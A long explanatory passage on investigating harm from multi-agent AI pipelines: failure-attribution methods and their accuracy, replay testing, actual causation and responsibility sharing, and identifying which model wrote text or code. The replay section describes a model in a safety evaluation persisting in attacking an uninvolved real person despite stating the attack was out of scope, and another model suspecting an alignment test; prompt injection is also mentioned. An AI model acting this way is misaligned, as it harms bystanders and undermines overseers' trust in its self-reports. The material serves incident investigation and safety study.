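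Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, do without a judge's reasoning altogether. They convert each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network reads the sequence forwards and backwards. The score for step *t* in a run of *T* steps is

score(*t*) = *ℓ*(*t*) + *β*Δ(*t*) − *γ*(*t* − 1)/(*T* − 1)

Here *ℓ* is the network's estimate that the step is faulty, Δ measures how abruptly the run changes around it, and *β* and *γ* are adjustable weights. The last term deliberately makes early steps more likely to be blamed, since late anomalies are often consequences of early mistakes. That assumption is sensible for debugging, but in a dispute between companies it puts the supplier whose agent acts first at a disadvantage.

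*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small network, but this one combines information about steps and agents. It processes what came before a step separately from what came after, because earlier events help to show whether the step was wrong, while later events show what it led to. It also compares each step with the usual behaviour of the agent that took it.

### How accurate they are

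Results on Who&When are comparable only if the methods had the same logs and the same help. The biggest difference is whether a method receives the correct answer to the task. The table gives step accuracy only for methods that don't receive it, so it leaves out FAMAS and DCFA.

| Method | Short logs (126) | Long logs (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 15.9% | 5.2% |
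| Step by step | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

StepFinder's figures come from its own paper. The rest come from Liao and colleagues, who took some from earlier publications. EMFA had the highest step accuracy in their comparison and identified the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs and 74.1% of the long ones. Its lead over the next-best method on the long logs was two logs out of 58, so small differences mean little here. When given the correct answer, DCFA averaged 44.8% on the short logs and 20.7% on the long ones across six models.

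Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better models. EMFA's results used GPT-4o, now an old model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models given ordinary prompts reached step accuracy of up to 52.4% on short logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on long ones (Claude Opus 4.8). The percentages imply test sets of only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, too few to show that a plain prompt now beats EMFA, but the results do suggest trying a current model before building anything elaborate. The choice of current model may not matter much, since *CatchBench* (2026) compared eight judges on 126 cases and found them all within one band.

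More seriously, trained methods transfer badly. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on TracerTraj, then ran them on Who&When without further training. All the figures below are for finding the exact step.

| Method | TracerTraj | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| ASCon | 63.3% | 20.1% |
| StepFinder | 52.7% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | 22.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a prompt | 32.7% | 22.3% |

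ASCon and StepFinder lost most of their advantage and scored a few points above random guessing. ASCon's scores were still useful as input to another model: adding them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt raised its accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%. AgenTracer's 26.6% is lower than the roughly 32% implied by the previous table for the same benchmark, which is a reason not to rely on numbers borrowed from another paper.

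The clinic therefore can't use a published accuracy of 63% to predict how well ASCon would do on leaflets. Zhu and colleagues trained StepFinder on failures from the same kinds of systems they tested it on, and the clinic has no comparable collection of failures. It could create one by inserting errors into good runs, but it would then have to show that the trained method also finds errors that occur naturally.

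### Why the step is hard to find

The most obvious difficulty is the length of the log. According to Wang and colleagues, the early methods found the exact step in about 15% of logs with ten steps and almost none of those with close to a hundred. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six frontier models on long runs and found the problem still unsolved. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of software engineering failures and came within three steps in 48.7%. Coming within three steps is useful in a run of several hundred, because a person can read the few steps around the one named, but it would not rule out any step in the leaflet's four-step log.

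Early errors are especially hard to locate because their symptoms appear late. A bad plan can look reasonable until an agent tries to carry it out, unlike a failed web search, which leaves an error message. Chen and colleagues divided Magentic-One's logs into thirds and found that their judge correctly located 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Most of that system's failures began early, often with a bad plan, so the judge was least accurate in the part of the log where most failures began.

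Attribution is also much less accurate when the agents' inputs are missing from the record. With full traces, Chen and colleagues' judge identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving only what each agent had produced, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%. Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, but this is relative to the lower score; the gain in step accuracy is about 13 percentage points. Giving the judge a working copy of the system on which to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy by another three points.

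When experts disagree about the labels, even a perfect judge cannot match all of them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that step labels are often ambiguous and may require expert knowledge. In the leaflet case, a benchmark whose only label was the conversion would count the missed check as a wrong answer.

People agree much better on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked people to sort failures on a coding benchmark into types, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task itself. Their agreement was 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a model that could run the code and its tests reached 0.833 agreement with them. Weaker models tended to misclassify the agent's mistakes as task defects. An investigator who can't defend an exact step may still be able to defend a broader finding, for example that the error arose inside the pipeline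 and not in the reference text.

### What a judge's answer leaves out

A judge that gives a wrong answer may still have detected the error. Zheng and colleagues ran seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the Who&When logs. For each step, they recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from those numbers.

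The probes did far better than the models' own answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14.3% of the short logs, and the probe found it in 47.6%. On the long logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode where the failure occurred but don't express it, which they call a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

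The researchers also tried to close this gap. Some attention heads, the components that direct a model's focus to particular parts of a text, concentrated on the faulty step, while others had the most influence on the answer. They took a vote among the first group and fed the winning step to the second. This raised the smallest Qwen model's step accuracy on the short logs from 23.8% to 38.1%. The method needs no labels for the log being investigated, but the researchers did use labelled logs to find these heads.

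The conclusion may be too strong. The probes were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not, so part of the probes' advantage could come from regularities in Who&When, such as the kind of step its experts tended to choose. Testing the probes on a different benchmark would help settle this. The test sets were also small (28.6% of the long logs is about eight logs), and it isn't known whether the largest models behave the same way. For an investigator, a judge's failure to find an error is weak evidence that the log contains no sign of one.

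### From failed tasks to harmful outputs

These accuracy figures mostly come from tasks that have a right answer, such as research questions and software repairs. Some harmful outputs are similar. The wrong dose is a factual error with a known correction, and it passed through the pipeline much as a wrong date would in a research task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can produce something wrong or unsafe without any error message, so a harmful run may look ordinary in the log. After the overdose, the clinic at least knows what the dose should have been, which helps. When Chen and colleagues' judge wasn't given the correct answer, its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for the agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% for the step.

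Other harms fit the definitions less well. If a person asks a pipeline for a convincing scam email and every agent does its job competently, the task succeeds and no step contains a mistake in the usual sense. There is a decisive error only if someone first decides that one of the agents should have refused, and a judge trained on wrong answers has no basis for deciding that. Deliberate attacks are also hard to attribute. When an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, its response may look sensible in the log because the instruction looked like a legitimate request.

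Reading only the failed runs can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Their example is ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack succeeded, the malicious content arrived in a response from an online service, and in most of the rest it came from local files. But 84.6% of all tests used service responses, so their share of the successful attacks does not show that they are more dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack, the data showed no clear difference between the two routes.

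The clinic can guard against this mistake by comparing the harmful run with ordinary ones. For example, the log may show that the employee approved the leaflet in four seconds. If the employee approves every leaflet that quickly, including hundreds of safe ones, the speed doesn't explain why this one was wrong, although it may still matter for responsibility.

Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic aid and warn against using it to judge or assign accountability automatically. The same caution applies to the other methods. EMFA identifies the wrong agent in about a third of the short logs, so a clinic that billed a supplier based on its output would often bill the wrong company.

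## Testing a suspected cause and dividing it among several contributors

A judge that reads a log can only identify a suspected cause. If the clinic still has a working pipeline, it can test the suspicion by replay, which means rerunning the pipeline from the suspected step with and without a correction.

### The replay procedure

To test the writing agent's conversion, the investigator works through four steps:

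1. Restore everything to its state just before the writing agent's step, including messages, files, memory, model versions and settings.
2. Put the original draft, with 0.5 mg, back in place and let the later agents continue from there. Repeat this many times and count the dangerous leaflets.
3. Do the same with a draft that differs only in giving 0.05 mg.
4. Subtract the second failure rate from the first.

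The second step, rerunning without the correction, is needed because the later agents are partly random, and on another try one of them might notice the wrong dose. Without these unchanged runs, we would credit the correction with recoveries that would have happened anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) call them a "paired placebo". They gave 13 models the logs of 62 failed runs and let each model replace one action per run, then continued each run five times from the replacement and five times from the original action. With the best model's replacements, the success rate was 51.3 percentage points higher than with the original actions. In five of the 62 runs, no model proposed a replacement that fixed the failure.

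Suppose the clinic gets 18 dangerous leaflets in 20 unchanged runs and 6 in 20 corrected runs. The difference is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and a rough 95% interval for it is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) = 0.60 ± 0.24

or 0.36 to 0.84. The conversion clearly mattered, though 20 runs of each kind don't show very precisely how much. This formula is also unreliable for small samples. If all the unchanged runs failed and all the corrected ones succeeded, it would give an interval of zero width, as if 40 runs had removed all doubt. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses Wilson intervals for the individual rates, which avoid this problem. Combining two of them gives about 0.30 to 0.77 for the clinic's difference.

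The six failures that remain after the correction also need an explanation. The editing agent may sometimes misplace a decimal point too, which the investigator can check by reading those six logs. If the investigator tests twenty harmless steps at the 95% level, about one will seem to matter by chance, so a step that stands out in a broad search should be tested again on a fresh set of runs.

Shah's method reruns an agent's step and measures how often the outcome changes, so it doesn't require a correct answer. But every later step runs again too. If the clinic reruns the research agent, that agent finds the same 50 micrograms, and the writing agent converts the figure again and probably gets it right this time. The research agent then looks like the cause, although its output hasn't changed. Shah therefore selects the latest step where a rerun still has a statistically clear effect. In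 the leaflet case that is the writing agent's step, provided that the editing agent and the employee almost never catch such errors.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair may come later than the earliest cause, so a successful correction doesn't always show where the error began. For example, telling the editing agent to recheck the dose could make the leaflet safe, but the writing agent would still have made the error.

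### What spoils a replay

The vendor may have retired the model, leaving only a newer version to test. Even the same version may give different answers when rerun on the same input. Shah notes that this can happen with hosted models even at temperature 0, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. In Shah's tests, a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did repeat its answers exactly.

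Web pages change as well, and somebody may have corrected the dosing page because of the overdose. The investigator can give the agents the stored results of the original searches instead of letting them search again. This works until an agent in a corrected run takes a different path and requests a page that no agent opened in the original run.

A saved state can also be incomplete without this being obvious. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, restored them and compared each continuation with the original run. The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, yet the continuation differed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The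 continuations from five restored copies of each state always matched one another, so comparing replays only with other replays would not have revealed the problem.

The final result was the same in all these runs, and no language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much such drift would matter to the clinic. It does support Pakhomov and Nijkamp's recommendation to compare an unedited replay with the original run and report how often they agree. Because their agents work in a simulated back office, Canale and Soulis could use a stricter check, re-executing every recorded action and requiring every response to match byte for byte before changing anything.

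If the pipeline exchanges messages with another company's agents, those agents will also respond to the rerun, perhaps differently than before, and a repeated order or email can have real effects. The investigator then has to simulate those agents, and the result depends on how good the simulation is. The employee's part can't be replayed, because anyone who knows about the overdose will check the dose. The clinic could ask colleagues who haven't heard about the case to review a mixed batch of leaflets, but that would measure what staff usually do, not what this employee would have done that day.

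Finally, the correction may add information. If the investigator replaces "0.5 mg" with "0.05 mg (check the decimal point)", the later agents receive a warning as well as a correct dose, and either could make the leaflet safe. For this reason, Canale and Soulis discard free-text explanations from the replacement action. The apparent source of a statement can matter as much as its wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which moving identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. A correction should therefore appear in the same place and form as the original error. If the error had already changed something else, such as a dose stored in the clinic's database, the investigator has to correct that too, or the agents' history will contradict what they find.

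### The AISI replays

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so an obvious explanation is that it attacked because it believed the maintainer was not real.

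Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replay. They restarted the model from just before a key action, with a summary of its earlier work instead of the full history. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. At each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, they ran the model 25 times for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results. From the same starting points, they also asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

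After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but the rate at which it continued the attack or prepared to did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it did so in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, that fell to 3 of 25.

This is fairly strong evidence that a lack of information about the maintainer did not keep the attack going. The model's answers were also a poor guide to its actions, which is a reason not to rely on interviewing an agent to find out why it did something. Among the other models put in the same position, Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, so the situation alone did not determine the result. However, Opus 5.5 was more likely to reason that it might be undergoing an alignment test, which may partly explain its restraint.

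The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly implied that real people were simulated. The researchers replaced these words with neutral wording in every run, so the baseline was not an exact rerun of the incident. The attacks continued, so the words were not necessary at that stage, but the study didn't measure their original effect.

The starting point of the replays matters too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in only 9 of the 43 original evaluation runs. That measure differs from how often the model continued this particular attack, but it suggests that much of what led to the attack happened before the point where the replays started. The model might have behaved differently if it had known from the start that the maintainer was real, before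 it had a plan to continue.

### When there are two errors

Correcting one step at a time tests whether the harm would have happened without that step's error. The test fails when two errors are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the writing agent gives ten times the proper dose in the leaflet, and a second agent, working separately on the timetable, writes "every hour" instead of "once a day". The leaflet remains dangerous if the investigator corrects only the dose or only the timetable. Both replays show a difference of zero, so the test wrongly indicates that neither agent contributed to the harm.

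Now suppose that one agent doubles the dose and the other doubles how often parents should give it. A child can tolerate twice the daily amount of this medicine but not four times. Correcting either error alone makes the leaflet safe, so each agent is a full cause under the test. As Shah points out, the two effects add up to about 2, although there was only one harm.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, address this by correcting errors both individually and in pairs. Their method lists every minimal set of corrections that makes the run succeed. The tenfold dose and the hourly timetable have one such set, which contains both corrections, while the two doublings have two sets of one correction each. The method found the complete list in all 90 simulated cases, averaging 25.3 replays instead of the 56.3 needed to try every combination. Replaying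 with one correction at a time found none of the cases that needed two. A test on 24 arithmetic tasks with a small language model showed the same pattern.

The method needs a clean version of each suspect message and information about which messages influenced which. When the researchers hid 10% of those links, it found the complete list in only 55% of cases. It also doesn't test pairs in which one error is downstream of the other. It can test the dose and the timetable as a pair, because two agents wrote them independently, but not the writing agent's error and the editing agent's.

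### Actual causation and two ways to divide it

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition of "actual cause" that handles both cases. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Let *A* = 1 if the dose is wrong, *B* = 1 if the timetable is wrong, and *D* = 1 if the leaflet is dangerous. In the first case *D* = 1 if *A* or *B* is 1, and in the second *D* = 1 only if both are. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

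1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event. Moving the other variables to that setting must not remove the outcome by itself while the event stays as it was.
3. The event contains no unnecessary parts.

The second condition is the important one. In the first case, suppose the timetable had been right (*B* = 0). The leaflet would still be dangerous because of the wrong dose, and correcting the dose would then make it safe. The wrong dose is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the wrong timetable. In the second case, each error passes the test without any imagined change to the other. Halpern and Pearl use the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest, and they also find that each match is a cause, whether one match would have been enough or the fire needed both.

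The definition doesn't wrongly exclude anyone here, but it gives the same result whether either error alone would have caused the harm or the harm needed both. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* = 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other votes have to change first, so the degree is 1/6. The dose and timetable errors each get 1/2 if either would have sufficed, and 1 if the harm needed both.

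These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they don't directly give shares of a repair bill. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives shares that add up to the total. It is calculated by adding the errors one at a time, in every possible order. Each error's share is the average increase in harm when it is added. With two errors, the harm appears when the first is added if either is enough, and when the second is added if both are needed. Each error comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2 in both cases.

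| | Either error is enough | Both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Result of correcting one error | Still dangerous | Safe |
| "Would it have happened without this?" | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Actual causation | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Smallest repair | Correct both | Correct either one |

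The Shapley value can therefore be used to divide a cost, but it doesn't help decide what to repair. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, a 2021 paper that proposes a Shapley-based measure, draws a related distinction between the degree of responsibility, which is meant to be comparable across situations, and the Shapley-based value, which compares participants within a single situation.

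Replays can estimate Shapley values, but testing every combination of errors takes many runs. Ten suspected errors have 1,024 possible combinations, so running each one 20 times takes more than 20,000 runs. Shah instead samples random orderings of the steps. On a simulated run where the harm needed two errors, this method assigned the errors 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about 0. The total is below 1 because the method reruns steps instead of correcting them, and a rerun step sometimes goes wrong again.

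Real agents also act in sequence, each with only part of the information. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) apply actual causation to a mathematical model of such teams. Because there are so many possible changes to consider, they search for actual causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising branches, and calculate each agent's degree of responsibility from the causes it finds. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first assess the group's blameworthiness by how far its members could together have avoided the outcome, given what they knew. They then divide that blameworthiness among the members with the Shapley value.

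### The editor and the employee who missed the error

In the original leaflet case, the writing agent introduced the wrong dose, and the editing agent and the employee failed to stop it. If both could have caught it, the harm required all three failures. Preventing any one of them would have made the leaflet safe, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3.

The last checker can receive even more of the blame. Suppose the leaflet contains both the tenfold dose and the hourly timetable, and the only check is the employee's approval. A proper check would have caught either error. The harm required the missed check but only one of the two errors, so the employee's degree of responsibility is 1 and each agent's is 1/2. The Shapley value gives the employee 2/3 and each agent 1/6, so the employee's share is twice the agents' combined share.

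These numbers depend on who counts as a checker. The clinic's director and the printer didn't check the dose either. If the investigator adds the director to the original case as someone who could have caught the error, the writing agent's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and adding the printer too reduces it to 1/5. The writing agent's supplier therefore benefits from finding as many negligent checkers as possible. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim is always relative to a model, and that whatever the modeller treats as background can't be a cause. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better describes the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that judgments of actual causation are subjective.

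One way to exclude the printer is to consider what normally happens. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that takes normality into account. On this definition, a missed check counts more readily as a cause if people in that role usually check. But "normal" may refer to the clinic's written procedure or to what its staff actually do. If the procedure requires a check against a reference text but everyone approves leaflets in four seconds, the employee's missed check is abnormal in the first sense and normal in the second.

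Replay can show how reliably the editing agent catches the error. The investigator gives it the wrong draft 20 times and counts how often it corrects the dose. If it corrects the dose 18 times, the miss in the harmful run was an unlucky slip, and Shah's rule selects the editing agent's step because a fresh decision there would probably have prevented the harm. If it never does, the rule selects the writing agent's earlier step. The rule therefore selects an editing agent that nearly always catches the error and passes over one that never does. That is reasonable for identifying when the harm became hard to avoid, but perverse for assigning fault.

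If the editing agent never corrects the dose, the investigator can give it an instruction to check figures and run the replay again. Suppose 18 of 20 leaflets are now safe. The missing instruction made a difference, but whether the clinic should have included it depends on what the clinic knew about the writing agent's errors and what it had asked the employee to do.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for what a person believed, but it has the same gap. It is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the person considered possible. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of ten marksmen who don't know which of them has the live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the employee thought that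 one leaflet in a thousand contained a dangerous error, the employee's degree of blame for approving this one is about 0.001. A pharmacist who looked at 0.5 mg and thought it 90% likely to be wrong would have a degree of blame of 0.9 for the same approval. Blame is therefore lowest for whoever trusted the pipeline most. To avoid that, the investigator has to use the beliefs the employee ought to have had, which the formula doesn't supply.

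## Identifying which model wrote a passage

Logs and replays both need data saved from the run. If the clinic has only the printed leaflet, the investigator has to infer who or what wrote a passage from the passage itself, which is called authorship attribution.

The idea of identifying a writer by style began with human authors. In 1963, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace published a study of the disputed *Federalist* papers, which either Hamilton or Madison had written. They compared how often each man used ordinary words such as "upon". Such words are good evidence because people choose them without much thought, whatever the subject. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), training also leaves regularities in a language model's style, which may persist across very different prompts.

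### What a model leaves in its text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on unseen answers. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To find out which features distinguished the models, they removed parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left.

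| What remained of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the evidence is therefore in word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the others. These habits belong to models from 2024, so they are not reliable evidence of which model wrote a leaflet in 2026.

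Formatting also differs between models. ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each list item in bold, and Claude used plainer lists. A pipeline can easily remove this evidence, since an editing agent may impose a house style and a printer may remove the rest. Models can still be identified without it, though. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller open models to write plain text, identification accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

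A model's word choices leave a less visible trace. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one of the likelier ones. These probabilities differ between models, so a passage from one model family should contain many tokens to which that family assigns a higher probability than others do. An investigator can rarely obtain the original model's probabilities, but can estimate them with another model.

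### Classifiers and likelihoods

A classifier such as Sun and colleagues' learns directly from labelled examples which source goes with which text. It can use any difference that separates the examples, including some that vanish with the next release. The alternative is to build a separate model of each source's writing and ask under which one the passage is most probable. Ko and colleagues take this approach in ATLAS (October 2026), which has four steps:

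1. *Adaptation.* ATLAS starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and leaves its weights unchanged. For each candidate family, it adds a small set of extra weights and trains them to predict the next token in about 30,000 texts by that family. All the trained weights together amount to 0.33% of the model. The training never asks ATLAS to guess an author.
2. *Token likelihoods.* ATLAS runs the disputed passage through every adapted version. For each token *t*, it records *p*ₖ(*t*), the probability that the version for family *k* gave that token after reading everything before it.
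3. *Clipping.* It compares each family with every rival, one token at a time, and gives family *k* the score

   *r*ₖ(*t*) = the product, over all rivals *j*, of min(*p*ₖ(*t*) / *p*ⱼ(*t*), 1)^(1/*T*)

The score is 1 if no rival gave the token a higher probability, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. A larger *T* reduces the penalty.
4. *Decision.* It averages the scores over all tokens and four values of *T* (1, 2, 4 and 8), then picks the family with the highest average.

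Clipping stops one unusual token from deciding the result. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and two candidate model families. Family A gives nine of the tokens twice the probability that family B does, but the tenth is an unusual drug name to which B gives 1,000 times the probability that A does. If we multiply the probabilities, A leads by a factor of 2⁹ = 512 on the nine tokens and B leads by a factor of 1,000 on the tenth, so B wins. With clipping at *T* = 1, a family's score on each token is its probability divided by the other family's, capped at 1. A scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.001 on the tenth, an average of about 0.90. B scores 0.5 on nine tokens and 1 on the tenth, an average of 0.55, so A wins.

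In a smaller training run with 10,000 texts per family, clipping made almost no difference on familiar material. But it raised accuracy on new model versions from 78.24% to 82.79%, probably because odd tokens are most likely to turn up in text from new versions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar material

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on MAABench, a collection they built to measure the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the texts a method was trained on and those it must judge. MAABench contains texts of 90 to 220 words from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The training texts come from one model version per family and cover news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews.

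The tests change the domain, the version or both. For new domains, the models wrote patent abstracts and forum questions, with instructions to write as a particular kind of person. For new versions, the collection uses three later releases from each family. For example, ATLAS had learned to identify the GPT family from GPT-5 text, and had to recognise text from GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.6.

| Test material | ATLAS | Strongest earlier method |
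|---|---|---|
| Same domains and versions as in training | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| New domains | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| New versions | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| New domains and new versions | 74.27% | 65.27% |

The choice of method hardly matters on familiar material but matters a lot on new versions, where even ATLAS is wrong about one time in six, or about one in four when the domain changes as well. The strongest earlier method in that harder test was Sun and colleagues' classifier, which Ko and colleagues rebuilt on a model the same size as ATLAS's.

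If the clinic knows which versions it used and the vendors still offer them, an investigator can have models A and B each write a thousand leaflets under the clinic's own instructions, then train the classifier on them so that the clinic's leaflets are no longer unfamiliar material. With only 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS still reached 98.65% when the test material matched its training. Those texts were each written by a single model in one go, so the investigator should also measure accuracy on leaflets that have passed through the whole pipeline.

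Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of text. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, tested the easier task of choosing which of two 500-word continuations the human author wrote and which a model wrote. One method compared the style of each continuation with that of the opening. When the model was GPT-4o, this method chose correctly for all 100 podcast transcripts but only 55 of 100 academic articles, where guessing would get about 50. Abbas also asked GPT-4o which continuation was human. It was right for 96 of 100 fiction passages but only 33 of 100 podcast transcripts, which is worse than guessing. Asking a chatbot who wrote a passage is therefore unreliable, and so is relying on an accuracy figure from another genre.

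### Books and other languages

In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more text solves the problem. They used GhostWriteBench, a collection of 325 books written by ten models and averaging about 49,000 words each. They scored attribution methods by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed texts and false attributions, and weights every model equally.

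Shetty and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short sequences in the text, using 10 to 35 books per model. It scored 0.96 on familiar genres and 0.92 on new ones. When they held out one model at a time, so that the right answer for its books was "none of these", the score fell to 0.28. A whole book is plenty of evidence for choosing among known models, but it doesn't by itself show that one of them wrote it.

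Shetty and colleagues' own method, TRACE, did better at this. It runs the book through GPT-2, a small language model, and records at each token how uncertain the model is about the next one. TRACE then plots every pair of neighbouring values to map how often, for example, high uncertainty follows low uncertainty. It compares this map with the maps of books by known models and gives no answer if none is similar enough. Its best score with unseen models was 0.58, but results varied so much between random divisions of the data that its lead over other methods is uncertain. In a small test on books by ten human authors, it attributed none of them to any of the models. Making it work on texts under 10,000 tokens, such as a leaflet, is still an open problem.

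Attribution also depends on the language of the text, which matters if the clinic prints the leaflet in Spanish. In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on news articles in 18 languages, written by human journalists and by seven models that are now old. Methods trained on all 18 languages reached a macro-F1 of 0.93. Across the whole set, the best method trained only on English scored 0.43, and the best trained only on Russian scored 0.68. La Cava and colleagues suggest that methods learn patterns from Russian's rich word endings that carry over to other languages. They found a similar advantage for other Slavic languages but didn't test the explanation directly. Either way, an investigator with a Spanish leaflet should train on Spanish text.

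### Code

Classifiers can also identify which model wrote a program. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) collected 32,000 C programs from eight models and trained a classifier called CodeT5-Authorship. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, and five models from different developers with 95.40% accuracy.

Much of this depended on comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. For a simple program that prints one line, GPT-4o added two comments and GPT-4.1 added none. In the five-model test, removing comments reduced another classifier's accuracy from 92.65% to 85.45%. Many companies reformat code automatically or have rules about comments, so this evidence may be weaker in a finished product. The tests were also rather favourable because the researchers made the programming tasks from 300 templates, using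 each about 13 times with different details. The classifier had therefore probably seen programs very similar to many of the test programs.

Related models are usually hard to tell apart, but a classifier separated GPT-4o from GPT-4.1 well. Sun and colleagues reached only 59.8% accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing gives 25%. The likely reason for the difference is that the four Qwen models were released together and had much the same training, while the two GPT models appeared about a year apart. Belonging to the same family is therefore a poor guide to how similar two models' writing is. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test collection for AI-written code, nevertheless tests only whether the family can be identified, because naming individual models becomes impractical as their number grows.

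If there are many outputs, an investigator can examine them together. Anubis, the test for code in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, takes a large set of programs written for the same task and asks whether most of them came from one suspected model. It works as follows:

1. It calculates how probable each program is under the suspected model and sorts the programs into buckets, each covering probabilities up to twice as high as the next.
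2. It has the suspected model write the same number of new programs and sorts them in the same way.
3. It compares how many programs from each set fall into each bucket. A large difference counts against the suspected model.
4. Within each bucket, it compares how often each individual program occurs in the two sets. This catches a different model whose programs happen to have a similar spread of probabilities.

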